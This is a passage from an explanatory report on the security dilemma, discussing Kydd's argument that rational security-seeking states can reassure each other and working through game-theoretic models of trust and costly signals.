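# Do fully rational security seekers ever fight each other?

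## What is a security seeker, and why might two of them fight?

In the study of international politics, a security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one actor takes to become safer make others less safe. If a country builds warships to protect its trade, for example, those ships could also raid the coast of its neighbour across the water. If the neighbour builds ships in reply, the first country has a new reason to worry. Scholars call it a spiral when each side's defensive steps raise the other's fear and provoke further steps. New weapons, new alliances and forces on alert can all start a spiral, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022), and neither side ends up better off.

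People who study the subject disagree about how much of this depends on somebody making a mistake. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, argued in 1997 that actors who want only security, and who reason well, can recognise and reassure one another, so that most spirals need a participant who is greedy or biased. Others answer that sound reasoning and modest aims are not enough. Judging between them takes a few terms and some care with the word "fight", which covers several quite different things. (The literature mostly writes about a state as if it were one person with wants and fears. That is shorthand for whoever decides on its behalf.)

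### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, defines "anarchy" as the lack of any authority that could police agreements. In this literature, the word does not mean chaos. Inside a well-ordered state, a person who settles a dispute with hired gunmen can expect the government to come after them, but there is no such authority between states. If two governments sign a treaty to cut their armies and one cheats, the other has no police to call. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that a state can therefore benefit greatly from cooperating if others do too, but face disaster if they do not. Governments know this when they choose whether to cooperate.

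John Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma", started from the same condition. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) argued that wherever groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, each fears attack and so gathers power. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. No group can ever feel entirely safe, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on", even if no group is wicked or mistaken.

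The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at about the same time. He wrote in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while historians writing much later often find that each side was half in the right and that "a terrible predicament" lay behind the quarrel. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, trace this predicament to a failure to empathize with the other side's fear. In their account, a government knows that its own intentions are peaceful and cannot see how anybody could take its army for a threat. A government that reasoned well could correct at least part of that error by remembering that foreigners cannot see its intentions, but Herz's circle contains no such obvious error to correct.

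Jervis, an American political scientist, put the idea most plainly when he argued that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure. Individuals can usually protect themselves without endangering others, for example by putting bars on their windows or moving to a safer street.

Jervis's own example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a strong fleet of its own, Britain saw it as an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring the British any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the German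 navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to German commerce. The case shows clearly how one state's defenses can threaten another, but it is a weaker example of two states that wanted only safety, since one important school of historians, as Fearon notes, holds that Germany wanted the war that followed.

### Motives, and what others can know of them

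In this report, a security seeker is an actor that prefers the status quo to anything it could take from others by force. A greedy actor would take from others even if its own security were assured. Both terms come from the political scientist Charles Glaser; older writing uses "status-quo power" and "aggressor".

These definitions depend on a state's motives, which can be hard to infer from its conduct. Jervis observes that a state content with its borders may still try to control land beyond them because it cannot otherwise count on supplies in wartime. This partly explains Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. States seek buffer zones for similar reasons, and these zones tend to grow. The British statesman Balfour complained that every five years or so there was a new sphere to guard, supposedly to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways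 kept moving further from India. A state that expands for such reasons, but would not have done so if someone could have guaranteed its safety, is not greedy in this sense, even if it looks greedy to the people whose land it takes.

Some critics find the division into two categories too simple. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler recall in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022) that Jervis partly agreed, since a state may seek only security on one issue and something more on another, or change over time. The Cold War superpowers shared an interest in controlling nuclear arms while each tried to undermine the other's place in the world. The simple division is still the right one to start with, because the disagreement is sharpest over states that seek only security.

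An actor's type is its hidden motive, here security-seeking or greedy, which others can only estimate. Booth and Wheeler argue that it stays hidden partly because nobody can fully know another's mind, especially when governments keep secrets and sometimes deceive. It also stays hidden because weapons are ambiguous. A shield can be used for defence, but it also helps an attacker who carries a sword. When the George W. Bush administration promoted missile defences as protection against Iran and North Korea, critics abroad replied that the same defences could support a disarming American nuclear first strike.

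A fully rational actor chooses the best action given its beliefs, and revises those beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should shift a probability. To judge whether the other side is greedy or a security seeker, it compares how likely the evidence would be in each case. If both types would build a fleet in the same circumstances, seeing a fleet should not change its beliefs about the other side's type. Being fully rational doesn't mean knowing that type or wishing the other side well, and a fully rational actor can still be wrong if the evidence happened to be misleading.

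The rationality condition excludes a good deal of real history. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* (2018) distinguishes spirals caused by blunders from those that are not. Some leaders wrongly believe that threats make other states compliant, and Van Evera counts Kaiser Wilhelm II among them. Other governments fail to notice that they are a threat. In 1950, for example, the United States missed China's vital interest in keeping American forces away from the Yalu river. An actor that weighed its evidence properly would not persist in either mistake for long. In the third kind of spiral, a state knows that its measures threaten its neighbour and would rather they did not, but sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera's scheme leaves out cases in which two actors each draw the best available conclusion from the evidence and the conclusion is false. Much of the argument over Kydd's thesis is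 about how often that happens.

### When firmness works and when it backfires

A government whose rival is arming can stand firm or make concessions. Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* describes two models of how this choice can go wrong. Standing firm provokes a frightened opponent in the spiral model, while making concessions encourages a greedy one in the deterrence model.

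*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, describes two paths to war. In a spiral, one side punishes the other, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other, angry or afraid, becomes more belligerent. The first side concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more, until two states with only minor differences are close to war. Under the deterrence model, the trouble begins when one side makes a concession. The other side decides that its threats worked and makes new demands. When the conceding side finally takes a firm stand, its opponent does not believe the warning, goes too far, and sets off a war.

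The remedies for a greedy state and an insecure one contradict each other, so a government has to work out which it faces. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, calls deterrence the standard prescription against a greedy state and finds no equally simple one for an insecure state. Booth and Wheeler give the example of Britain in the mid-1930s, unsure about the new Nazi regime. Confronting German rearmament might inflame German nationalism, but accepting it might let Germany gain an advantage. Herz later used Nazi Germany as the example of a state driven by ambition rather than fear, but British ministers did not have his hindsight. The MIT notes complicate the choice by adding the aggressor that does not know it is one, with which concession may be the safer course.

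When two security seekers face each other, the spiral model describes their situation, but neither can be sure of that because the other might be greedy. A security seeker that arms against that possibility then looks somewhat greedy to the other side. Jervis told Booth and Wheeler in a 2014 interview that he thought of the spiral model and the security dilemma as the same thing. Van Evera prefers to separate them, which seems better for this question. The spiral model, as the MIT notes describe it, depends on actors misjudging how the other side will react, so it cannot by itself explain what happens between actors who do not misjudge this.

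### Three meanings of "fight"

"Fighting" can mean mistrusting the other side, arming against it, or going to war with it. Mistrust is a belief that the other side is unlikely to be a security seeker. Arming is an action, and it takes money that both sides would rather spend on something else. The United States and the Soviet Union mistrusted each other and armed for four decades without a direct war.

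Booth and Wheeler hold that a government can never be fully certain of the present and future motives of those able to harm it. If any doubt counts as mistrust, then even fully rational security seekers mistrust one another. That leaves open whether their doubt shrinks or grows as they watch each other act.

The pessimists have a stronger case about arming. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, concludes that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, in India's World, summarises a 2026 article in which John Mearsheimer takes the same view: "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". States may arm even without doubts about each other's motives. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose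 in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arming to deter makes peace less valuable to the state that pays for the arms, so its rival arms further to deter it from attacking. However, the states in this model have disputes whose outcomes depend on their arms, so the result does not carry over directly to two actors who want only to keep what they have.

War is harder to explain because, as Fearon's 1995 article points out, it is costly and both sides know this beforehand. Whatever settlement the fighting would produce, both would do better to agree on it without fighting. An explanation of war between rational states must therefore show what stops them from striking such a bargain, and the security dilemma alone does not. Suppose one state arms and its neighbour becomes so insecure that it attacks. If the first state foresaw the attack, we still need to know why the two did not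 come to terms. If it did not, it miscalculated, and we need to know why they could not clear the matter up by talking. Fearon grants that anarchy may well foster arms races, but he explains war mainly by two further conditions: private information that a side has reason to misrepresent, or promises that a side would later have reason to break.

Two rational security seekers could always mistrust each other a little and often arm, yet hardly ever go to war. Showing that they arm is therefore not enough to show that they go to war.

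### The stag hunt

Jervis uses a story from Rousseau to explain the position of states that are content with the status quo. Some hunters surround a stag. If they all stay at their posts, they catch it and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others get nothing. Each hunter most wants everyone to stay, and the worst outcome for him is to stay while another runs. Each therefore wants to cooperate if the others will, but not otherwise.

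Two security seekers deciding whether to arm are in much the same position. Neither wants the other's land, so being the only one with weapons would cost it money and gain it little that it values. Each would rather save the money if the other does too, but if the other arms, it wants weapons as well.

Jervis suggests three reasons a hunter might doubt the others even though all of them prefer stag: another hunter might not understand the situation, might lack self-control when the rabbit appears, or might fear that someone else is unreliable. Full rationality rules out the first two. The fear is harder to remove, and a hunter who voices it spreads it, because the others then have reason to expect that hunter to chase the rabbit, and so a reason to chase it first.

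People often confuse the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, because defecting exploits a partner who cooperates and protects against one who does not. Defection is therefore the only rational choice if the players meet only once, though Jervis notes that the game comes to resemble a stag hunt if they go on meeting indefinitely. According to *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2006), a review of Kydd's later book of that name, analyses of world politics usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. The choice of game matters here because certainty that the other player will cooperate is enough to produce cooperation in a stag hunt, but not in a single prisoner's dilemma, where a player with that certainty still defects.

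A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how easily the difference can be overlooked. It discussed building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum favoured building. Jervis remarks that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, but identifying the game requires knowing whether Britain preferred that outcome to having the only railway. If it did, this was a stag hunt, and good evidence about Russian intentions might have saved Britain the money. If Britain preferred to have the only railway, no evidence about Russia's present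 intentions would have changed its choice.

That second preference need not come from greed. Leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis stresses, so a government might want a one-sided advantage only as insurance against a peaceful neighbour that may not stay peaceful. The stag hunt fits two security seekers best when each expects the other's restraint to last.

A hunter's choice also depends on how badly he would fare if the others deserted him. Jervis writes that a man who will starve unless he eats today is likely to take the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions a great deal. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown itself because it had the sea to protect it and stable politics at home, but Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait. Its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the governments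 of smaller states, a claim British leaders rejected. Even if both countries wanted only to keep what they had, Austria would have needed far more trust than Britain before it could safely leave its neighbours alone.

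## Why does Kydd say that security seekers do not fight each other?

Metternich's Austria could safely leave its neighbours alone only if it had a good deal of trust in them. Trust here means the probability that one state assigns to another being a security seeker. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), Kydd argues that such trust can come from the evidence governments leave of their motives, both at home and abroad, which other governments can usually read. Two states that want only security should therefore come to recognise each other as such, and then they have little to fight about.

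### The view Kydd argued against

Kydd was arguing against structural realism, the school that explains states' behavior by anarchy and the distribution of power rather than by the character of their governments. Its founder, Kenneth Waltz, drew more on Rousseau than on Hobbes. In this view, people need not be warlike by nature to end up fighting, because their situation can push them into it, as in Herz's circle of fear and arming.

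Offensive realists take this furthest. According to *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, they think states must assume the worst about each other's intentions, and so compete even when none of them means any harm. Rosato still holds a view close to this.

The argument combines two claims, that governments cannot tell who is peaceful and that any remaining doubt is reason enough to compete. The second claim is hard to reconcile with full rationality, because a fully rational actor weighs the worst case by its probability and also considers the harm of treating a peaceful neighbour as an enemy. For a government that arms against everybody, the resulting hostility may be more dangerous than trying to cooperate would have been. Glaser made a similar argument in *Realists as Optimists* (1994). Kydd's article concentrates on the first claim. If governments can see each other's motives, they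 have less doubt to worry about.

### What would peaceful states be afraid of?

The year before, the political scientist Randall Schweller argued in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996) that structural realists, also called neorealists, assume states care more about keeping what they have than about taking what they lack. He asked why any state would feel threatened if that were true of all of them. In a town that had never had a burglary, nobody would think of buying a lock.

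E-International Relations' *To What Extent has The Theory of Realism Dominated the Study of Security?* quotes Schweller's conclusion that "the security dilemma falls away" if all states are fairly sure that none wants to expand. There is also no dilemma if every state is greedy and everyone knows it. States are then in danger, but they have not misunderstood each other, and restraint would only invite attack. The dilemma requires peaceful states that cannot rule out a greedy one. Schweller thought structural realists had left greedy states out of their theory while still relying on states' fear of them.

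A structural realist can reply that states never are sure. Schweller's condition has two parts, that all states want only security and that they know this about each other, and the reply grants the first while denying the second. A mistaken fear can start an arms race as well as a correct one can. This is the point at which Kydd extends Schweller, by arguing that security seekers can usually find out that they are dealing with one another. (Schweller made an exception for situations in which striking first pays, where knowing the other side's motives may not be enough.)

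### The steps of the argument

In outline, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Security seekers come into conflict because each suspects that the other may be greedy.
2. Greedy states and security seekers want different things, so in some visible matters they act differently.
3. Other governments can observe these acts and, if they reason well, will usually draw the right conclusion.
4. If doubt remains, a security seeker can find some gesture that is convincing and that it can afford.
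5. A greedy state cannot keep up the same conduct for long.
6. Once two security seekers recognise each other, neither has a reason to attack.

Most of Kydd's critics dispute only one of these claims. Rosato denies that governments can draw the right conclusion from what they observe. Evan Montgomery denies that states can safely make convincing gestures, since a state that disarms enough to persuade its rival may leave itself open to attack. Critics who worry about first strikes accept that the two sides may fully understand each other's motives, but deny that this is enough to keep the peace.

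### Where motives show

Kydd points to four kinds of evidence about a state's motives: its ideology, its treatment of minorities at home, its treatment of weak neighbours, and its military and arms control policy. Greedy and peaceful governments should tend to choose differently in each area, though not always. The openness of democracies makes all four easier to interpret.

The strength of an observation as evidence depends on the size of that difference. In an invented example, a government thinks its neighbour is equally likely to be greedy or a security seeker, then sees it leave a weak third state alone. If 80 per cent of security seekers would do so but only 20 per cent of greedy states, Bayes' rule raises the government's trust from 50 per cent to 80. If instead 70 per cent of greedy states would hold back, perhaps because the third state has a strong ally, trust rises only to about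 53 per cent.

A democracy debates foreign policy in parliament and the press and passes its military budget in public, so a plan of conquest would need many people to approve it or keep quiet about it. Kydd infers that when a democracy really is a security seeker, other governments can find this out. The inference is most useful between two democracies. If only one state is open, its closed neighbour can learn about it, but the open state learns little in return, and in a stag hunt both sides need to be confident that the other will cooperate. An open debate also includes hawks, and foreigners have to guess whether the hawks will be in office after the next election.

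**Ideology.** An ideology that calls for conquest is an obvious warning. Kydd also thinks a peaceful ideology can reassure other states. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why in terms of "audience costs", the penalty that voters or allies impose on a leader who breaks a public commitment. A leader who publicly supports a pacifist ideology would lose support by starting a war later. That loss matters only to a leader who is planning a war, so a peaceful leader should be more willing to make the commitment.

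Yoder sees two difficulties with this argument. First, a pacifist commitment also ties a leader's hands against third states that may be dangerous, so even a peaceful leader has reason to avoid one. Second, many publics are hawkish and would sooner punish a leader for conceding too much than for breaking a promise to cooperate. Experiments that Yoder cites found that audience costs are weaker for assurances than for threats, or do not exist. If that is right, a peaceful ideology ties a leader's hands less tightly than Kydd supposed, although it may still reveal something true about what the leader and the voters want.

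**Minorities at home.** The idea is that a government's treatment of a minority gives some indication of how it behaves when nobody can stop it, because a minority, like a small neighbouring state, often cannot defend itself. Nazi Germany persecuted its Jewish citizens for years before it invaded Poland. But this evidence is weak on its own. The United States maintained racial segregation well into the twentieth century without trying to annex Canada, and many governments must treat a minority badly for purely domestic reasons.

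A strong state can often take land from a weak neighbour at little risk. A greedy state would be tempted to do so, so restraint is evidence that a state is not greedy, and Yoder lists it among the signals that Kydd and Glaser identify. Taking land is harder to interpret, because a state may do it out of fear, as Jervis's examples of buffer zones show. Governments can also claim this motive falsely. According to Yoder, Soviet leaders after the Second World War attributed their conduct in Eastern Europe to insecurity and temporary military need, when the real disagreement was over democracy and self-determination.

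A state's motive is sometimes hard to identify because one act could serve several purposes. China's push for control in the South China Sea might be about natural resources, national identity, regional military power or command of the trade routes. Yoder points out that the first two motives would matter little to the United States and the last two a great deal, and that China has an incentive to claim a harmless motive whatever its real one is.

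The opposite error is also possible. In the late nineteenth century the United States had several disputes with Britain in the Western Hemisphere, over matters that America cared about far more than Britain did. These were settled in America's favour as its power grew, and the two countries then turned out to largely agree on the broader questions. A British official who had judged American intentions from the earlier disputes would have been too pessimistic.

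**Arms and arms control.** A state can signal peaceful intentions by cutting its forces, signing treaties that limit them, or buying defensive weapons even where offensive ones would be more efficient. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. A state that never meant to attack gives up less by taking such steps than one that did, and the formal theory of signals is based on this difference. As Yoder notes, Kydd concedes that these gestures can require honest states to give something up too.

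### Weak evidence, added together

None of these four kinds of evidence would settle the matter alone, so Kydd's case is stronger if a government considers them together. Suppose each kind is only twice as likely to come from a security seeker as from a greedy state. An observer who starts at even odds and sees favourable evidence of all four kinds should double the odds each time, reaching sixteen to one, or about 94 per cent confidence that the state is a security seeker.

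That calculation assumes that the four are independent, given the state's type. If a greedy government that fakes one of them would fake the others too, the later ones add nothing, and trust stays at about 67 per cent. A government can sign a treaty for show, but it would find it much harder to run a free press for show, or to keep a whole population attached to a peaceful creed that the government itself did not believe in. So although each piece of domestic evidence is weaker, the domestic evidence is useful because it is less likely to have been faked.

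Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, so competition will remain the norm. Kydd and others replied in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2016). Kydd's argument does not strictly need evidence as reliable as Rosato demands, because a fully rational government needs only enough trust to make cooperation the better bet. But a state in Austria's position may need to be 95 per cent sure of its rival, and evidence that would have satisfied Britain would then be too weak. Rosato's objection is therefore strongest for exposed states facing a rival that is both secretive and able to feign good intentions.

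### Can a greedy state pass for a peaceful one?

Kydd argues that most states that look peaceful do so because they are. To imitate them, a greedy state has to leave alone the things it wants, which is harder the more it wants them. Yoder reports that models of reassurance consistently support this for the greediest states. In these models, such states reveal their aims early, or even exaggerate them, in the hope of a better settlement, although doing so brings opposition.

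Nazi Germany partly fits the pattern. Yoder notes that it reassured Britain and France by presenting its aggression as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans. That story could explain the moves into Austria and the Sudetenland in 1938 but not the occupation of Prague in March 1939, and by the end of that month Britain had promised to help defend Poland. The disguise lasted about a year from the annexation of Austria, which was long enough for Germany to gain Austria, the Czech border fortifications and then the Czech arms industry. The harm a greedy state can do therefore depends on how long it can hide its aims compared with how long it needs to hide them.

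A greedy state that is rising may be able to hide its aims for much longer, because waiting makes it stronger. This is Yoder's most serious objection to Kydd's claim that greedy states cannot imitate security seekers for long. While the greedy state is weak, open aggression would provoke stronger states to act against it and might end its rise, so it does better to cooperate now and make its demands later. A peaceful rising state would cooperate too, so cooperation does little to distinguish the two.

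Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which had not yet done much to challenge the existing order. Some American observers noted that a hostile China would have been just as cautious, because caution would let it avoid containment and keep growing. China's restraint didn't show that it was hiding anything, but an American who applied Bayes' rule correctly would have learned less from it than Kydd's argument suggests, and would have had to look harder at evidence that did not depend on China's relative weakness.

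### How strong the conclusion is

Kydd's subtitle, *Why Security Seekers Do Not Fight Each Other*, makes no exceptions, but Kydd's later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), is a better guide to the claim. In a passage that Yoder quotes, Kydd writes that signals able to separate the types "will always be available". If reassurance fails, "the natural interpretation is that at least one of the parties was" not a security seeker, or in Yoder's vocabulary had incompatible goals. Kydd applies "always" to the means of reassurance but calls the inference from failure only "natural", which leaves room for exceptions. The claim is therefore that fully rational security seekers can reassure each other and normally will, not that they never come into conflict. When two states do end up in conflict, we should suspect greed or bias in at least one of them.

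Even this claim combines two ideas, and security seekers could rarely end up in conflict without it being rare for conflicts to have security seekers on both sides. Suppose reassurance fails in one in ten pairs of security seekers and in eight in ten pairs that include a greedy state. If 50 of 100 pairs consist of two security seekers, reassurance fails in 5 of those and 40 of the others, so 40 of the 45 failures involve a greedy state. If 90 of the 100 pairs consist of two security seekers, it fails in 9 of those and 8 of the others. More than half of the failures are then between security seekers, even though the failure rate for such pairs is still one in ten.

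The numbers are again invented, but they matter for how historians might use Kydd's argument. If greedy states are rare, historians cannot infer from a rivalry that at least one of the states in it was probably greedy, even if Kydd is right about how well security seekers get along. Schweller's challenge doesn't settle this, because suspicion of greed can do harm even when few states are greedy.

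Kydd also uses "conflict" in a limited sense. In the 1997 article, as Yoder quotes it, reassurance is about "conflict avoidance", which means showing one's motives so that no conflict of interest arises. Kydd distinguishes this from bargaining over a conflict that both sides know exists. Two states may each want only to keep what is theirs and still both believe that a certain valley is theirs. Learning that the other is sincere would not settle who gets the valley. They would have to bargain, and Fearon's explanations of why bargaining between rational states can fail would apply in full.

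Where the two sides agree on what belongs to whom, Kydd's argument rules out war more reliably than it rules out arms racing. A careful government may buy weapons while it gathers evidence about the other side's aims. Kydd treats arms races directly in a formal model published the same year. Yoder, who is generally sceptical about reassurance, accepts that even when power is shifting, signals can carry enough information to prevent full-scale preventive war between states with compatible goals. When the shifts are large, though, signals often don't fully distinguish these states from those with incompatible goals, and the result is costly competition short of war. American policy towards China roughly fits this pattern, since uncertainty about Chinese aims led the United States to hedge but not to attack.

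## How can a gesture prove that its maker is not greedy?

A gesture fully distinguishes the two types only if security seekers would make it and greedy states would not. Kydd's article *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) works out when that can happen, and the 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* returns to the theory. The book concludes that two security seekers can come to cooperate even if each begins by strongly suspecting the other of greed. The article requires that security seekers be more willing than greedy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. A worked example shows how much the result depends on this condition.

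### How much trust does cooperation need?

Suppose two states each choose once, at the same moment, whether to cooperate (for example, by keeping a small army) or defect (by arming or attacking). The payoffs below are illustrative and show how much each type of state values each outcome.

| What happens | Security seeker | Greedy actor |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 3 | 5 |
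| Both defect | 2 | 2 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | 0 | 0 |

The columns differ in one number. Because of that difference, a security seeker has the preferences of a stag hunt player, and a greedy actor has those of a prisoner's dilemma player.

A security seeker's best choice depends on its trust, q. If it expects other security seekers to cooperate, cooperating yields 4 with probability q and 0 otherwise, an average of 4q. Defecting yields 3 with probability q and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + q. Cooperating is at least as good when 4q ≥ 2 + q, so the trust threshold is 2/3.

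Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same answer. If the partner cooperates, a security seeker gains 1 by cooperating too (4 instead of 3). If the partner defects, it loses 2 by cooperating (0 instead of 2). It should therefore cooperate only if the odds that the partner will cooperate are at least two to one, a probability of 2/3. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, derive a general formula for this cutoff, which also gives 2/3 for these payoffs.

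A more exposed state needs more trust before it cooperates. If the payoff for being exploited were −17 instead of 0, a security seeker would lose 19 by trusting the wrong partner, so it would have to be 95 per cent sure of its partner before cooperating. Metternich's Austria was in roughly this position.

With the payoffs in the table and even odds, two security seekers will both defect. Each gets 2 when it could have had 4, although neither has reasoned badly.

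### What the gesture has to cost

Suppose both states can make a gesture before the main choice, at the same time and in full view, and everyone expects security seekers to make it and greedy states not to. If both states make the gesture, they take each other for security seekers and cooperate. If either state does not, the other treats that state as greedy, and both defect in the main choice. This expectation can last only if neither type of state would do better by acting against it.

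A security seeker that makes the gesture gets 4 if the other side is also a security seeker, which has probability q. If the other side is greedy, it reveals this by not making the gesture, both defect, and the security seeker gets 2. The security seeker's average payoff is 4q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 2q, minus the payoff it gives up to make the gesture. It would get 2 without the gesture, so it will make the gesture if this loss is no more than 2q.

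A greedy actor that imitates the gesture can exploit any security seeker it meets. If q is the chance of meeting one, the imitator's average payoff is 5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 3q, minus whatever it loses by making the gesture. A greedy actor that stays honest gets 2, so imitation gains it nothing if the gesture lowers its payoff by at least 3q.

When q is 0.5, these limits are 1 for the security seeker and 1.5 for the greedy actor. A gesture that lowers a security seeker's payoff by 0.8 and a greedy actor's by 1.6 satisfies both. A security seeker expects 2.2 if it makes the gesture and 2 if it doesn't, while a greedy imitator would expect only 1.9. Two security seekers who meet will recognise each other, cooperate, and finish with 3.2 each, even though their initial trust was below the threshold of 2/3.

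A gesture that imposes the same loss on both types can never prove that its maker is not greedy. The loss would have to be at most 2q for a security seeker to accept it and at least 3q to deter a greedy actor, who gains more from being trusted. A government that burned a tenth of its treasury in public would prove that it badly wanted other states to trust it, but a greedy government wants that too. Peaceful speeches fail for the same reason, since neither type loses anything by making them.

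Gyarmathy and Lukyanov do find some use for a message that requires the same sacrifice from every sender. In their model, "bad" senders, who always choose conflict, also send the message just often enough to leave its receiver undecided. The message prevents some conflicts without proving anything about the sender. But this requires bad senders to be indifferent about whether to make the sacrifice. With the payoffs in the table, a greedy actor would eagerly make any sacrifice that a security seeker would accept.

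If a greedy actor loses at least 1.5 times as much by making the gesture as a security seeker does, some size of gesture will work at any level of trust, q, above zero. For example, if the greedy actor loses twice as much, the gesture works at q = 0.5 when a security seeker loses between 0.75 and 1. At q = 0.1, the range is 0.15 to 0.2. Smaller gestures are enough at low trust because a greedy actor expects to find few others it can exploit, so even a small loss deters it. A security seeker has equally little hope of finding a partner, so it won't accept a larger loss.

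So very suspicious states need gestures they can make small, such as withdrawing one regiment instead of ten. Signing a peace treaty doesn't qualify, because a country either signs it or doesn't.

As trust rises, a state has to sacrifice more for its gesture to prove anything, because greedy states gain more by imitating it. *Trust cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* describes a similar problem for a state that readily returns cooperation. Hostile states then have a strong reason to cooperate for now, so their cooperation is weaker evidence of good intentions. A less generous state learns more about others' intentions, but it misses the short-term benefits of cooperating with hostile states.

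### Kydd's version: cooperate on something small first

In Kydd's own model, the gesture is an early act of cooperation. As *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* describes it, the two sides play the same game twice, but the first round's payoffs are multiplied by a weight. If the weight is 0.2, the first round matters a fifth as much as the second. Both sides see what happened in the first round, revise their trust, and choose again.

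Cooperating in the first round is risky for both types, because both value their security and lose equally if the other side exploits them. A greedy state also gives up its own chance to exploit the other side. A security seeker doesn't want that chance, and if its partner cooperates too, it does better in the first round than it would have done by defecting.

The outcome depends on trust and on the size of the first round. When trust is high and the first round is small, both types cooperate in it, so neither side learns anything, and greedy states cheat in the second round. When trust is low and the first round is large, security seekers are afraid to cooperate, so everyone defects. When trust is low and the first round is very small, greedy states imitate security seekers some of the time, so cooperation is only weak evidence that a state is not greedy. When trust is low and the size of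 the first round falls within a range between these two, security seekers cooperate and greedy states do not, so one round reveals every state's type.

Kydd's main result is that this middle range exists at every level of initial trust. Security seekers can cooperate, in the book's words, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", but they have to start with a smaller gesture when they trust each other less.

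The range can be calculated from the payoffs that *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* uses to present the model. A security seeker gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting, 0 from mutual defection and −1 from being exploited. A greedy state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting, and its other payoffs are the same. Either type therefore gains 2 from being trusted in the second round if it meets a security seeker, so with trust t it expects to gain 2t.

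Cooperating in the first round hurts a greedy state more than a security seeker. A greedy state that cooperates does worse by 1 than if it had defected, whatever its partner does, so its loss is the weight on that round. A security seeker does better by 1 if its partner cooperates and worse by 1 if not, so its expected loss is the weight times (1 − 2t). The weight must be at least 2t to deter greedy states, and at most 2t/(1 − 2t) for security seekers to take the risk.

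| Initial trust | Smallest weight that deters the greedy | Largest weight a security seeker will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

So Kydd is right that the range never closes with these payoffs, but it becomes very narrow. At 33 per cent trust, the largest workable first round is three times the smallest, so almost any sensible choice will work. At 1 per cent trust, the two states must agree on the size of their first step to within about 2 per cent, and real governments can't measure stakes that finely.

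The result also depends on how much greedy states gain from being trusted. In the earlier table that gain was 3, against 2 for a security seeker. With those payoffs, Kydd's method of playing a smaller version of the same game first could not fully separate the types if trust was below 2/7, or about 29 per cent, whatever the size of the first round. When trust is that low, the partner will probably defect, and both types lose the same amount when it does. At 10 per cent trust, a greedy actor loses only about 12 per cent more than a security seeker in the first round, well short of the 50 per cent needed to separate them. Making the round smaller doesn't help, because it reduces both losses in the same proportion.

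Kydd's conclusion in his 2000 article depends on security seekers being more willing than greedy states to take the risk, after allowing for what each type hopes to win by it. They always are with the payoffs in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, but not always with those in the earlier table. The conclusion therefore holds at every level of trust for some plausible payoffs but not all. Where it does not hold, states would need a gesture designed to hurt greedy states more than security seekers.

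A gesture can separate the two types more easily when they expect to interact for longer. Suppose the main game in the earlier table is played five times after the small first round. A greedy actor posing as a security seeker does best by cooperating four times and exploiting its partner in the last round. It then gains 11 more than it would from constant mutual defection, while an honest security seeker gains 10 more. Since the two types gain almost the same from being trusted, the gesture only has to reduce the greedy actor's payoff by a tenth more than the security seeker's, and Kydd's method works with trust as low as about 9 per cent. Kydd (2000), in *Overcoming Mistrust*, shows that small first gestures can also build trust among more than two players, and models how trust can arise when they interact repeatedly.

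### Gestures that cost a greedy state more

Almost any real gesture of restraint reduces a state's protection, which greedy states and security seekers both value. It may also reduce the state's chance of conquest, which only a greedy state values. With the payoffs in the first table, a gesture can work if a greedy state values the lost chance of conquest at least half as much as the lost protection.

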